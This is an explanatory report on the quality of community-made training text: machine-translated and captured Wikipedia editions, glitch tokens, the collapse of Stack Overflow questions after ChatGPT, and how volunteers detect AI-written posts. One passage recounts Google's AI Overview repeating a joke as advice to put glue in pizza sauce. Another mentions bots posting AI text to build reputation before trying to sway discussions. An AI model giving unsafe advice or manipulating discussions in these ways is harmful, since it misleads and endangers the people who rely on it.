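Closing a Wikipedia edition doesn't delete the copies already made of it. The 2023 Wikipedia dataset on Hugging Face, for example, has a Greenlandic section. A translation program could therefore train on the mistakes of earlier translation programs, and an editor who didn't speak the language could use it to write more articles. Yarowsky described the result to Rivero as "learning from a bad version of what you already have".

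It is doubtful that this has happened to Greenlandic, because better text exists elsewhere. By law, the government must publish its texts in both Danish and Greenlandic, and the newspaper Sermitsiaq has published every article in both since 1958, according to Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024). The newspaper also got its own working AI translator. A source quoted in a separate Polar Journal report says that models like ChatGPT have suddenly begun to translate Greenlandic well. So models improved while the encyclopedia stayed bad. Its bad pages may still have slowed that improvement or affected particular words, but they did not prevent good translation. A language without a bilingual government or newspaper would have less protection from bad pages.

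Other editions have similar problems on a larger scale. When Rivero was writing, the second-largest Wikipedia was in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines with about 16 million speakers, and a single bot had written almost all of it. Multilingual BERT was also trained on that edition. Judah reported that volunteers on four African editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures come from people who know the sites well, not from random samples, and they don't measure how bad the translations were.

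### Croatian Wikipedia

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how Croatian Wikipedia had plenty of moderation, but a small group of administrators controlled the edition from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. When other editors objected, the group reverted their changes and blocked them. An outside assessment, quoted in The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, concluded that the group's members seemed to be "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". The article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustaše regime during the Second World War, called it a collection and labour camp and played down the number of victims.

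Serbian Wikipedia is similar in size and age to the Croatian edition and uses a closely related language, but it largely escaped the same problems. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of both communities to find out why. They suggest that the Croatian edition was an attractive target, was slow to give newcomers positions of power, and relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since it rests on only two main cases. Still, it suggests that developers can learn little about a site's text by counting its moderators.

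Most of the edition was probably sound. In a 2011 comparison of 250 randomly chosen articles with their counterparts in the national Croatian Encyclopedia, specialists judged 91% of the Wikipedia articles neutral, compared with 98% of the encyclopedia's. The comparison took place early in the takeover, and the figure may have fallen later. Someone checking a random sample of a captured edition would mostly read about uncontroversial topics such as rivers and football clubs, and could easily judge the edition fit for training.

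Capture also reverses the signals that developers might use to screen Wikipedia, such as quick reverts. On Croatian Wikipedia's political pages, the administrators undid corrections and left the distortions in place. A developer who built preference pairs from those reverts would have trained the reward model to prefer the distortions.

Multilingual BERT's languages included Croatian, so its training data included text from the captured edition of Wikipedia. I know of no test that traces the effect of that text on a model's answers. A researcher could start by asking a model about Jasenovac in Croatian and in Serbian, but any difference in the answers might come from newspapers or forums in the two languages. To attribute the difference to Wikipedia, the researcher would need to train another model without the captured pages.

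The group lost control in stages. Smallbones (2021) reports in the Signpost article *Croatian Wikipedia* that the group's leader, known as Kubura, had an "army" of false accounts, and that he was banned from every Wikimedia site in November 2020 through a community discussion. (The Record attributes the ban to the Wikimedia Foundation.) Other members lost their administrator powers in March 2021, and editors began correcting the articles. The repair required outside attention and took roughly a decade.

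### A joke in Google's search summaries

In May 2024, someone searched Google for help with cheese that kept sliding off a pizza. The AI Overview, a summary shown above the search results, included advice to mix about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. The advice came from a joke a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

Most subreddits would leave up a silly reply in a thread about pizza because it harms nobody who can see that it is silly, so it is hard to blame the moderators. The failure came at retrieval, where the joke matched the question closely because it answered someone with the same problem. The model then restated the joke as advice, without the thread that had made its tone obvious. The joke may also have been in the model's training data, but the error did not depend on that, and changing the search results could fix it without retraining.

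Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote at the end of May that forums were often a good source of first-hand information but sometimes led to unhelpful advice, such as putting glue on pizza. Google restricted satire and humour in its search summaries and relied less on users' posts where they might mislead. In June, after the bad page had been removed from the results, people who asked how much glue to put on a pizza still got an amount, now sourced to a news article about the original mistake.

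### Usernames from a counting forum

Members of the subreddit r/counting count upwards together, one number per comment. Some have posted tens of thousands of times. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered that several r/counting members' usernames made OpenAI's models behave strangely. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other usernames produced evasions or insults.

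The cause was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. OpenAI's tokenizer started with single bytes, the units computers use to store characters, and repeatedly merged the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. After enough merges, a common word such as "because" becomes one token, while a rare word stays split into several. A username that appears on thousands of comments can also become one token.

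A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers start out random and become useful as the model trains on different sentences containing the token. OpenAI probably built the tokenizer from text that contained a lot of r/counting, but trained the models on text that contained very little of it. The usernames' tokens would then have appeared so rarely in training that their embeddings stayed close to meaningless. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the tokenizer's training text, but it fits the models' behaviour well.

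In this case, the effect on the models was clear and anyone could reproduce it, unlike in the Wikipedia cases. But nothing was wrong on the site. The counters followed their rules carefully, and a developer would have had good reason to leave millions of consecutive numbers out of a model's training text. The mistake was filtering the text for one stage but not the other.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's handling of the names within weeks, and its later tokenizers split "SolidGoldMagikarp" into ordinary pieces. But the general problem persisted in newer models. *Fishing for Magikarp*, a 2024 paper by Sander Land and Max Bartolo, examined a wide range of them and found tokens that had received very little training in models from several developers. Developers can run the same search before release and either remove these tokens or train on them.

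## The fall in contributions to Stack Overflow, compared with Reddit and Wikipedia

Scots and Greenlandic Wikipedia had too few competent people to check what others wrote. Stack Overflow still has plenty of experienced users with the power to edit, close and vote, but hardly anyone asks questions there now. People posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and about 1,400 in July 2026. AI systems probably caused most of this fall, although the site was already shrinking before ChatGPT came out. Contributions to Reddit and Wikipedia seem to have changed much less.

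### Counting the questions

The fullest series comes from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for searching the network's database. In the results that PPC Land (2026) published, the number of questions asked each year on Stack Overflow passed one million in 2011, peaked at 2,183,926 in 2016, and was still 1,336,266 in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The site received 788,512 questions in 2023, about half as many (398,648) the following year, and only 108,981 in 2025. In the first seven months of 2026, people asked 12,322 questions, about as many as the site received every two days in 2016.

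Reports often give different counts for the same month. PPC Land's figures date from early August 2026. Pang and colleagues give 108,563 for November 2022 and, from an earlier count, 25,566 for December 2024. For December 2025, the developer news site DevClass gave 3,862, which Hermes (2026) repeats in *The Ghost Town Graph*, while Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gave 3,607. The count for July 2026 was 1,304 as of 15 August, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026).

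| Month | PPC Land, early August 2026 | Other counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 207,204 | |
| November 2022 | | 108,563 |
| December 2024 | 17,938 | 25,566 (earlier) |
| December 2025 | 3,314 | 3,862 (earlier) |
| January 2026 | 2,910 | |
| June 2026 | 1,076 | |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,304 (later) |

The query counts questions by posting date, which doesn't change, so a past month's total can fall only if questions leave the database, mainly through deletion. Authors delete some of their own questions, volunteers vote to delete others, and scripts remove many closed or unanswered questions, some after nine days and some after a year.

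About 30% of the questions in the earlier count for December 2024 had disappeared by August 2026, and nearly 10% of the questions from July 2026 disappeared in about a week. New questions on Stack Overflow seem far more likely to disappear than the established answers that Liu tracked on the network's other sites.

Deletion also distorts comparisons between months, because older months have had longer to lose questions. Wikipedia's article on Stack Overflow puts the fall from December 2024 to December 2025 at 78%, and PPC Land's own figures give 81.5%. Using the earlier count for both months gives 85%. People must also have asked more than 207,204 questions in March 2014, the peak month, so PPC Land reasons that the true fall since then is probably steeper than the 99.3% it calculated. The 34% rise from June to July 2026 becomes 21% with the later July count, and June's count may also have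 dropped since.

One remedy is to count each month's posts the same length of time after the month ends. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, requests the total for each complete month once from Stack Exchange's official interface and stores it, so later deletions don't change the figure. For training data, though, the count that shrinks as posts are deleted is arguably more useful, because Stack Exchange's dumps also leave out deleted posts.

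A much lower figure, about 300 questions for January 2026, spread widely at the start of the year, but it covered only the first few days of the month. Readers were already commenting on Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) on 5 January. The total for the full month was 2,910, or about 94 a day, so 300 questions is roughly three days' worth.

The latest figure is also doubtful. Hermes, an AI system that writes a blog, reported in late October 2026 that the count had dropped below 1,000 a month. That would fit the trend, but the post doesn't give the exact count or the month. If the month was October, the count was incomplete. July is the latest month with a dependable count.

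### The decline before ChatGPT

Many accounts, including The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, date the decline from 2014. A common explanation, given in Slashdot's January story, is that Stack Overflow made its moderators more efficient around that time and closed questions more aggressively.

Closing a question can discourage someone who spent time writing it from ever asking another. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% had problems such as closure, an unexplained negative score or a lack of replies. But a lack of replies isn't a moderation decision, and some of those users would have left anyway.

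The timing also doesn't fit very well with the idea that stricter closing drove people away in large numbers in 2014. March 2014 was the highest single month, but annual totals stayed above two million through 2017 and peaked in 2016.

The fall may also reflect saturation. By the mid-2010s, Stack Overflow already had answers to most of the common questions about popular programming languages, and people who found those answers through a search engine had no reason to post new questions. A larger archive also makes any new question more likely to duplicate an old one. Closures could therefore rise even if nobody's standards changed, which would make moderation look stricter to newcomers than it was.

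Researchers could try to separate these explanations by comparing newcomers whose questions got just enough votes to be closed with newcomers whose questions fell one vote short. The questions in the two groups should be similar in quality. If both groups returned to the site equally often, closure itself would be a weak explanation.

Closing an unclear question keeps vague answers out of the archive, and closing a duplicate directs readers to a page that volunteers have already improved. But if closures also drive away people who would later have asked good questions, the archive becomes smaller as well as tidier. The tidying would be visible in snapshots of the archive immediately, while the missing questions would become noticeable only years later. How to judge volunteer curation therefore depends partly on whether closures drive people away.

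According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, around 2020 programmers also began joining groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram, where asking questions was more relaxed. The article adds that Stack Overflow had no response to the growing popularity of video. An answer in a private chat group may be as good as one on Stack Overflow, but crawlers usually can't reach it and nobody edits it afterwards.

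Together, these causes produced a fairly slow decline. Questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, or about 8% a year. The decline sped up to about 15% a year from 2020 to 2022, partly because 2020 had been unusually busy during the pandemic. If questions had kept falling by 15% a year after 2022, people would have asked about 817,000 in 2025, but they asked only 108,981.

This calculation doesn't prove that AI caused the difference, since a decline can speed up by itself. When fewer people ask questions, experts have less reason to visit, questions wait longer for answers, and more people stop using the site. But something must have changed around the end of 2022, because the decline went from 15% a year to 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025.

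### Estimating the effect of ChatGPT

The most careful estimate of ChatGPT's effect uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at an affected site with that at similar unaffected sites. Suppose posts fall by 30% on the affected site and by 10% on the others. Posting is then at 70% of its earlier level on the affected site and 90% on the others, so the estimated effect is a fall of 1 − 70/90, or about 22%.

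For this comparison, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, chose four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were the Stack Exchange network's mathematics sites, because early ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics. The others were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The data ran from January 2019 to early June 2023. In simplified form, the model was:

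**log(weekly posts) = site's usual level + effect of that week + site's own trend + β × (Stack Overflow after ChatGPT)**

The "usual level" accounts for Stack Overflow's much greater size. The week effects remove anything that hit all five sites at once, such as the Christmas holidays. The separate trends allow each site to be growing or shrinking steadily already, so the slow decline since 2016 doesn't count towards ChatGPT's effect. What remains is β, the extra change on Stack Overflow after the release. (The researchers actually used a close relative of the logarithm that also works when a site has no posts in a week.)

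They estimated β at −0.17, which means a fall of about 16% (1 − e^−0.17) in questions and answers combined. Given the standard error, the true fall could plausibly be from about 5% to 25%. For questions alone, the estimated fall was about 11% and not significant at the usual 5% level.

The 16% fall is an average over the months after the release. The effect grew during that time and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the final version of the study gives this later figure, a 25% fall within six months.

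In the raw data, weekly posts to Stack Overflow fell by a third over six months, from about 60,000 to 40,000. At the previous average rate of decline, about 7,000 weekly posts a year, that drop would have taken nearly three years.

The estimate depends on the four other sites showing what would have happened to Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. Some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, and some mathematicians probably used it too. Their sites may also have lost posts as a result, which would make the effect on Stack Overflow look smaller than it was. The estimate could also be too large. Stack Overflow was the only site in the comparison treated as affected, so anything else that reduced posts there alone that winter, such as a slump in hiring programmers in Western countries, would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

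Two findings make the AI explanation more convincing. Posts fell more than average for widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript, which ChatGPT had plenty of text to learn from. Posts about CUDA, the software for running calculations on Nvidia's chips, may have risen slightly, though the increase was not statistically significant. A general loss of interest in Stack Overflow wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Pang and colleagues report that a separate study by Gordon Burtch and colleagues found a 12% decline in daily visits and a drop of more than 10% in questions after ChatGPT's release.

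The larger fall since mid-2023 is harder to attribute. By then, the comparison sites were becoming less useful for comparison, because newer models were good at mathematics and Chinese companies were releasing their own models. Poleg warns against blaming AI alone, since the 2023 moderation strike and later changes in policy on AI-written posts also disrupted the site. The strike can't explain the estimate of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, because the effect had already reached 25% by April 2023 and the strike began in June.

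Search engines may have added to the later losses by answering questions on the results page. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users, in which Google's AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% when they appeared. Because users were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the summaries reduce visits to websites in general. But Google introduced them widely only in 2024, after Stack Overflow's annual questions had fallen by 41%.

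### Which questions disappeared

Losing repetitive questions would matter less for training data than losing unusual ones, since thousands of pages already explain how to reverse a list in Python. In a paper described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release. After seven months, new questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Many of these questions were about unusual combinations of technical subjects.

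*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, found a similar pattern. It took 30 Python questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025 and used a language model to grade their difficulty. Basic questions fell from a third of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later. Intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, and advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

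Advanced questions now make up a larger share of the total, but the total is much smaller, so people aren't necessarily asking more of them than before. If the Python shares held for the whole site, people would have asked about 16,300 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,100 in December 2025. That would be a fall of 87%, compared with 96% for all questions.

The size of the shift in difficulty is also open to doubt. Han and colleagues had four people grade 324 questions as a standard for the language model, but tested the model only on the 124 questions where all four agreed. Its accuracy on more ambiguous questions is unclear. The researchers also measured how many branches and loops the code in each question contained. Across 13 languages, this measure ended only about 4.9% above its earlier trend, a much smaller change than the grades suggest. However, code can be difficult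 without having many branches, particularly when the problem lies in how two programs interact.

Other research broadly supports this. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* cites one study that found questions had become more complex and better documented since ChatGPT's release, and another that found they had become harder and longer.

Han and colleagues also tested whether people stopped asking about the subjects AI handled best. They used the number of earlier Stack Overflow questions on a subject as a rough measure of how much training text was available. The share of questions about popular topics fell after ChatGPT's release, while the share about rare ones rose. They found no similar shift in data from 2019 to 2022. The number of questions fell for all 30 programming languages in the study, but generally faster for popular ones than for languages such as Prolog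 and Fortran.

They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that easy questions declined almost entirely within popular subjects. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions changed by −0.13 percentage points for popular tags (the labels users put on questions) and by −0.11 for rare ones. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. Rare tags made up about 0.2% of all tags users had assigned, so a real decline among them could easily look like noise.

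The decline in easy questions may do more harm than it seems. Han and colleagues point out that beginners often learned how to ask and answer on easy problems, and some of the people who now answer advanced questions started that way. Easy questions about new software may also be missing from a model's training data, which could include thousands of explanations of a Python loop but none of an installation error in a program released last month.

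Votes give some indication of a post's quality. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the upvotes and downvotes each post received in its first five weeks and found no significant change after ChatGPT's release. They concluded that people had stopped posting good material as well as bad. The result can't establish whether quality stayed the same, because the number of voters was changing along with the number of posts. It also covers only the first six months after the release.

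### Which contributors left

Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about who left. Burtch and colleagues found that newer users accounted for most of the decline while experienced ones stayed active, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow*. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that users of all experience levels posted less, according to INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland found that high-reputation users began leaving faster in 2022, according to InfrastructureNews (2026).

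*Stack Overflow's Decline Signals a Bigger AI Knowledge Problem*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes Ching's explanation, "signal compression". Experts volunteer partly because a good answer shows what they know. If anyone can produce a similar-looking answer with AI, an expert's answer no longer stands out, and the reward for writing it shrinks. Experts might then leave even if plenty of questions remained.

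That is a plausible motive, but ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. If experts began leaving faster earlier that year, ChatGPT can't have started it, although programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot were already available. Experts may also have left because there was less for them to do. Stack Overflow had about 28% fewer questions in 2022 than in 2020, and people who enjoy answering hard questions may have stopped finding any.

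The studies also measure different things. A person who stays on the site but posts half as often lowers the number of posts without counting as a departure. Experience can mean years of membership, number of posts or reputation. A user who joined in 2010 and wrote one popular answer has many years of membership and perhaps a high reputation, but very few posts. It is therefore possible that newcomers accounted for most of the missing posts while the most reputable users also became more likely to quit.

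In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) grouped users by what they posted rather than by how long they had been on the site. Among users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release, they classed those whose posts were at least 80% questions as consumers and those whose posts were at least 80% answers as producers. Consumers made up only 1.2% of users and producers 2.2%, since about 95% of users had posted fewer than ten times.

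After the release, producers wrote about 0.2 fewer answers per user each week, down from around 3.8. They asked about as many questions as before. The share of their answers that askers accepted rose by 2.3 percentage points. Consumers asked slightly fewer questions and wrote more answers on average, but askers accepted a smaller share of those answers.

Fewer consumers answered questions after ChatGPT's release, although Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have lowered the barrier to answering. In their breakdown, 7,308 consumers had answered at least one question before the release. Of these, 4,506 stopped and 2,802 continued at almost exactly the same rate. Only 611 others began answering, so the number of consumers who answered anything fell by more than half, to 3,413. The average rose mainly because occasional answerers dropped out.

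Some of these changes would probably have happened without ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues chose people who were unusually active in the first year, and such people tend to be less active later. Someone who asked ten questions while learning a language may not need to ask ten more the next year. Without a similar group from an earlier period, it is hard to tell how much of the fall AI caused.

The loss of newcomers could eventually weaken volunteer curation as well. Users gain the power to close and delete questions by earning reputation, mostly from other people's votes. A newcomer in 2026 has few questions to answer and probably few readers to vote on the answers. Existing users keep their powers, so there is no immediate shortage. But if they leave over the next decade, hardly anyone will have earned enough reputation to replace them.

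Even established users may be earning fewer points. In a comment on a 2023 post by Stack Overflow about its traffic, a member since 2011 wrote that old questions used to bring in about 75 points a month and now brought in barely half that. One person's account is weak evidence, but points from old posts depend on people visiting and voting, so a drop in points may reflect a decline in readers that the number of questions doesn't capture.

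### Why Reddit and Wikipedia fared better

Burtch and colleagues found no comparable drop in Reddit's programming communities after ChatGPT's release. *Good Question!* (2026), which summarises the result, notes that these communities have stronger social ties. People use programming subreddits to argue about languages, show off projects and complain about work, as well as to ask for help. ChatGPT can provide the help, but it can't replace the other programmers they talk to. Stack Overflow discourages that kind of conversation, so people had little reason to stay once they could get answers elsewhere.

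Comparing Stack Overflow with programming subreddits holds the subject roughly constant. Programmers on both sites had the same access to ChatGPT and were about as likely to try it. If AI alone determined whether people posted, the subreddits should have declined too. The difference suggests that Stack Overflow's design, including its strict limits on what people may ask, made it easier to replace. But the two sites differ in too many ways to single out strict moderation as the reason.

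The number of posts can also stay stable while the mix of people posting changes. Kim and colleagues cite research in which newcomers posted more in factual subreddits after ChatGPT's release, while expert users posted less in some subreddits with many loyal members. Newcomers' posts may be less useful as training data than experts' posts, and some of the new posts may be AI-written. According to Huxiu, the developer Pieter Levels has complained that promotional bots have taken over Reddit. Burtch and colleagues studied the period soon after ChatGPT's release, so their findings can't show that Reddit is still unaffected in late 2026.

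The clearest change on Wikipedia is in readership. PPC Land reports that human traffic fell by 8% over a year, but total visits rose because crawler traffic grew by more than human traffic fell. Total visits therefore don't show the decline in human readers.

Stack Overflow relies on people with problems to post questions, so when someone asks an AI system privately instead, the site directly loses a public post. Wikipedia editors can write, correct and update articles without waiting for a question, so losing readers to AI doesn't necessarily reduce the number of edits.

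There are signs of an effect on editing, though. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which page views and edits declined more for articles that closely resembled ChatGPT's answers. Han and colleagues report that growth in page views and edits had stagnated, especially for content readily available to AI. These effects are far smaller than the fall in questions on Stack Overflow.

New editors also come from among the readers. Someone who notices a wrong date in an article can correct it there, but an AI answer may repeat the date without giving the reader an obvious way to fix it. *Good Question!* traces this worry to 2015, when Dario Taraborelli called it the "paradox of reuse": the more useful a site's content is elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit the site. A small fall in readers could matter most on editions with only a few dozen active users, where losing one regular editor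 can leave thousands of articles unwatched.

Stack Overflow also depends on newcomers differently from Wikipedia, in that it relies much more on new questions to bring in new information, because people rarely edit old answers. A question about a program's latest version often prompts the first public explanation of what has changed. Wikipedia's editors return to old articles, so even an edition that gained no new articles could stay current.

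### Stack Overflow's reply

Stack Overflow has long objected to being judged by the number of questions on the site. Techzine reported that the company considered this a poor measure, and the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told ITPro that "Stack is far from dead" in *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it*.

On 29 October 2026, the company's senior vice president of community responded at greater length in a post titled "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". According to the extract in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the post argues that critics have mistaken a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of knowledge. A programmer using an AI system in a code editor may now get an answer that began as someone's post on Stack Overflow.

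Stack Overflow still has roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which people and models can use whether or not anyone posts new ones. Question counts, however, measure the supply of new contributions rather than the use of old ones. The archive can have nothing about software released this year even if its use is growing.

The post also cites the company's 2026 survey of developers, which had 30,903 responses from 169 countries (Stack Overflow, 2026). *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents were visiting Stack Overflow less for simple questions, while 16% were visiting more to check the sources of AI answers. The company acknowledges that the 16% figure was lower than a year earlier. When they needed an answer, 83% of respondents searched online and 70% asked AI.

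These figures support the claim that some people use Stack Overflow to check AI, but not that checking has made up for the lost visits. The survey probably over-represents people who still use the site, since Stack Overflow runs it. The number of responses has also fallen, from more than 49,000 in 2025.

Even before the latest fall, a survey by Stack Overflow (2025) found that 82% of users visited the site at least a few times a month, but 68% rarely or never took part in asking and answering questions. The site can therefore keep many of its visitors while losing nearly all its new material. Because so few users take part, a few more people posting could make a noticeable difference, especially now that 50 extra questions a day would double the monthly total.

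The company is also trying to get contributions in other ways. It has revived Developer Story, a feature that lets programmers display their expertise and past contributions, which could restore some of the recognition that Ching thinks experts have lost. It has also launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents share knowledge and check solutions. If the agents' site became busy, it could produce a lot of new text about current software. But the monthly count of human questions would no longer be a good measure of the company's supply of text, and volunteers would have to judge a different kind of material.

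## AI-written posts and the work of removing them

The AI systems that drew questions away from Stack Overflow also let anyone produce answers to the questions that remained. A language model can write a plausible answer in seconds, but an expert may need ten minutes to find out whether it is right. At that rate, someone who pastes in 20 answers in an hour creates more than three hours of work for volunteers. The volunteers have to check even the answers that look good, because a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

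### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow banned answers from ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot's release. The moderators who were on the site that weekend imposed the ban after consulting the company. They called it temporary because they didn't think they had the right to make a permanent rule, but it was still in force in July 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026).

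The moderators' main reason was the work of checking answers. ChatGPT's answers were often wrong, looked as if they might be good and took almost no effort to produce, so people who couldn't judge them were posting thousands. This had "effectively swamped our volunteer-based quality curation infrastructure". In the original text, which Willison (2022) quoted the next day, spotting a bad answer required a reader with "at least some" expertise, but the current version has "significant" expertise.

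Votes did not reliably filter out wrong AI-written answers. In a 2024 study by Samia Kabir and colleagues, which Liu cites, about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions contained incorrect information. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to accepted human answers about a third of the time, usually for their style. Models are far more accurate now, so fewer AI-written answers should be wrong. But the remaining errors may be harder to find, and volunteers still have to read correct answers to check them.

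Because checking every post takes too long, moderators act against the people who post AI text. They can suspend someone for AI posts that would otherwise be acceptable. The ban on AI text covers everything except users' profiles, and it forbids using AI to reword an answer.

### Rules on other sites

Stack Exchange lets each of its sites choose its own policy on AI-written posts. Where a site allows AI text, the person posting it must credit the AI, as they would any other source. By April 2023, 18 sites had announced bans, according to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026).

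Stack Exchange sites have different rules on AI-written content. Software Engineering Stack Exchange's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* forbids AI text altogether. MathOverflow's page of the same name concerns the mathematics in a post, and volunteers will probably delete the post if they think AI produced that mathematics. Server Fault lets people quote an AI system if they name it and use the quotation to support their own answer.

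Reddit leaves rules about AI-generated content to each subreddit. For *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits in November 2024. Among those they could compare with an earlier collection, only 1.2% had a rule about AI, but the number had more than doubled since July 2023. In the largest 1% of subreddits, 17% had one. The overall figure is low partly because two-thirds of subreddits had no published rules. Rules about AI images were more common than rules about AI text, so even fewer subreddits had a rule against AI-written posts. Moderators can sometimes remove these posts under general rules, such as a ban on plagiarism.

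English Wikipedia now bans AI-generated articles to protect a "purely human-written corpus", according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), but *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the edition allows AI under narrow conditions. Its G15 rule also lets administrators quickly delete pages that show clear signs of being written by a language model without human review. German Wikipedia has considered an outright ban, and other editions have developed their policies unevenly.

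### How volunteers recognise AI text

*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2025) draws on interviews from the summer of 2023 with 15 volunteer moderators who together looked after more than 100 subreddits. The researchers sought out communities that restricted AI, so these moderators were probably more worried about it than most.

Twelve of the moderators looked for repetitive arguments or wording typical of AI. Six checked the poster's account, for example to see whether the writing style had suddenly changed, and four compared the post with the way regular members wrote. Four also relied on their knowledge of the subject. For example, a moderator of r/museum, a subreddit about art, would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of.

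How rules against AI-written posts affect a site's accuracy depends on how moderators enforce them. Moderators who check the facts can catch human errors as well as AI ones, but those who judge by style may remove a correct answer and leave a wrong one that sounds human.

Three moderators said AI had increased their workload because they had to read long posts in full before judging them. Seven thought people had posted less AI text once there was a rule against it. However, one moderator of r/explainlikeimfive pointed out that bots don't read rules, and moderators of the largest subreddits described bots posting AI text in bulk. Some bots used these posts to build reputation points before trying to influence discussions.

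Lloyd and colleagues didn't test whether the moderators' judgements were right. Most of the moderators were confident in their methods, but they had little way of discovering which AI-written posts they had missed, because nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake.

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours volunteers spend on this work. More recently, a forum moderator with a small team wrote in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?* that the work was becoming time-consuming and led to arguments. The moderator set up an AI agent, based on GPT-5.5, to flag suspicious topics by new members and send those members a polite explanation. Human moderators can overrule it. The moderator found it very accurate and much faster, but didn't report an error rate or the number of hours saved.

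Wikipedia's volunteers have organised the removal of AI-written text through WikiProject AI Cleanup since 2023. According to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, they now check whether the cited sources support the text, as well as looking for stock phrases. In an article about a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, they found an AI-written passage whose German and French sources were real but irrelevant. The French one was about a different organism.

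The project's guide suggests starting with a suspicious sentence, checking its citations and then looking at the same editor's other recent additions. One volunteer has built a tool to help find citations that don't match the text, but it makes mistakes. Editors can also report difficult cases on a public noticeboard. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough to justify speedy deletion.

Editors don't always explain what made them suspicious. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) sorts the reasons they give into types. It lists 26 labels that point to a guideline, noticeboard or similar authority, and 24 that are circular, such as "AI slop" or "obvious". Only two refer to detection tools, and one label is "Vibes". These are counts of different labels, so they don't show how often editors used each one. Some editors may have had good reasons they didn't write down, but someone reviewing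 their decisions later would find little to check.

### False accusations

A wrongful accusation can drive a good contributor away from a site. One moderator in the Reddit interviews described watching a suspect for a while before deciding. Ordinary users are not always so careful, and a moderator of a political subreddit complained that users accused each other of using AI.

In 2023, Stack Exchange tested AI detectors on posts written before ChatGPT's release. The detectors wrongly flagged 32% of the posts, give or take 6 points, according to the company's May 2023 policy on Meta Stack Exchange. Requiring several detectors to agree lowered the error rate to about 12%. The company told moderators to stop relying on detectors or intuition, which led to a dispute and a strike.

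In *GPT on the platform* (June 2023), Philippe reported one AI detector's error rates on behalf of Stack Exchange's community team. The detector wrongly flagged about one in 5.5 human answers at its normal setting and one in 13 at a stricter setting. The team wanted fewer than one in 50, but the detector achieved that only at a setting so strict that it might have missed most AI text.

Even a false-positive rate of one in 13 is poor when AI text is rare. Suppose AI wrote 25 of every 1,000 answers, which was roughly the company's estimate for Stack Overflow in early 2023. The stricter setting would wrongly flag 75 of the 975 human answers. Even if it also caught all 25 AI answers, three-quarters of the answers it flagged would be human-written.

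Moderators may have been more accurate than these detectors. A person writing as a Stack Overflow moderator on Meta Server Fault said that detectors had not been a primary factor in Stack Overflow's removals, because moderators had seen within about two weeks that the detectors were unreliable.

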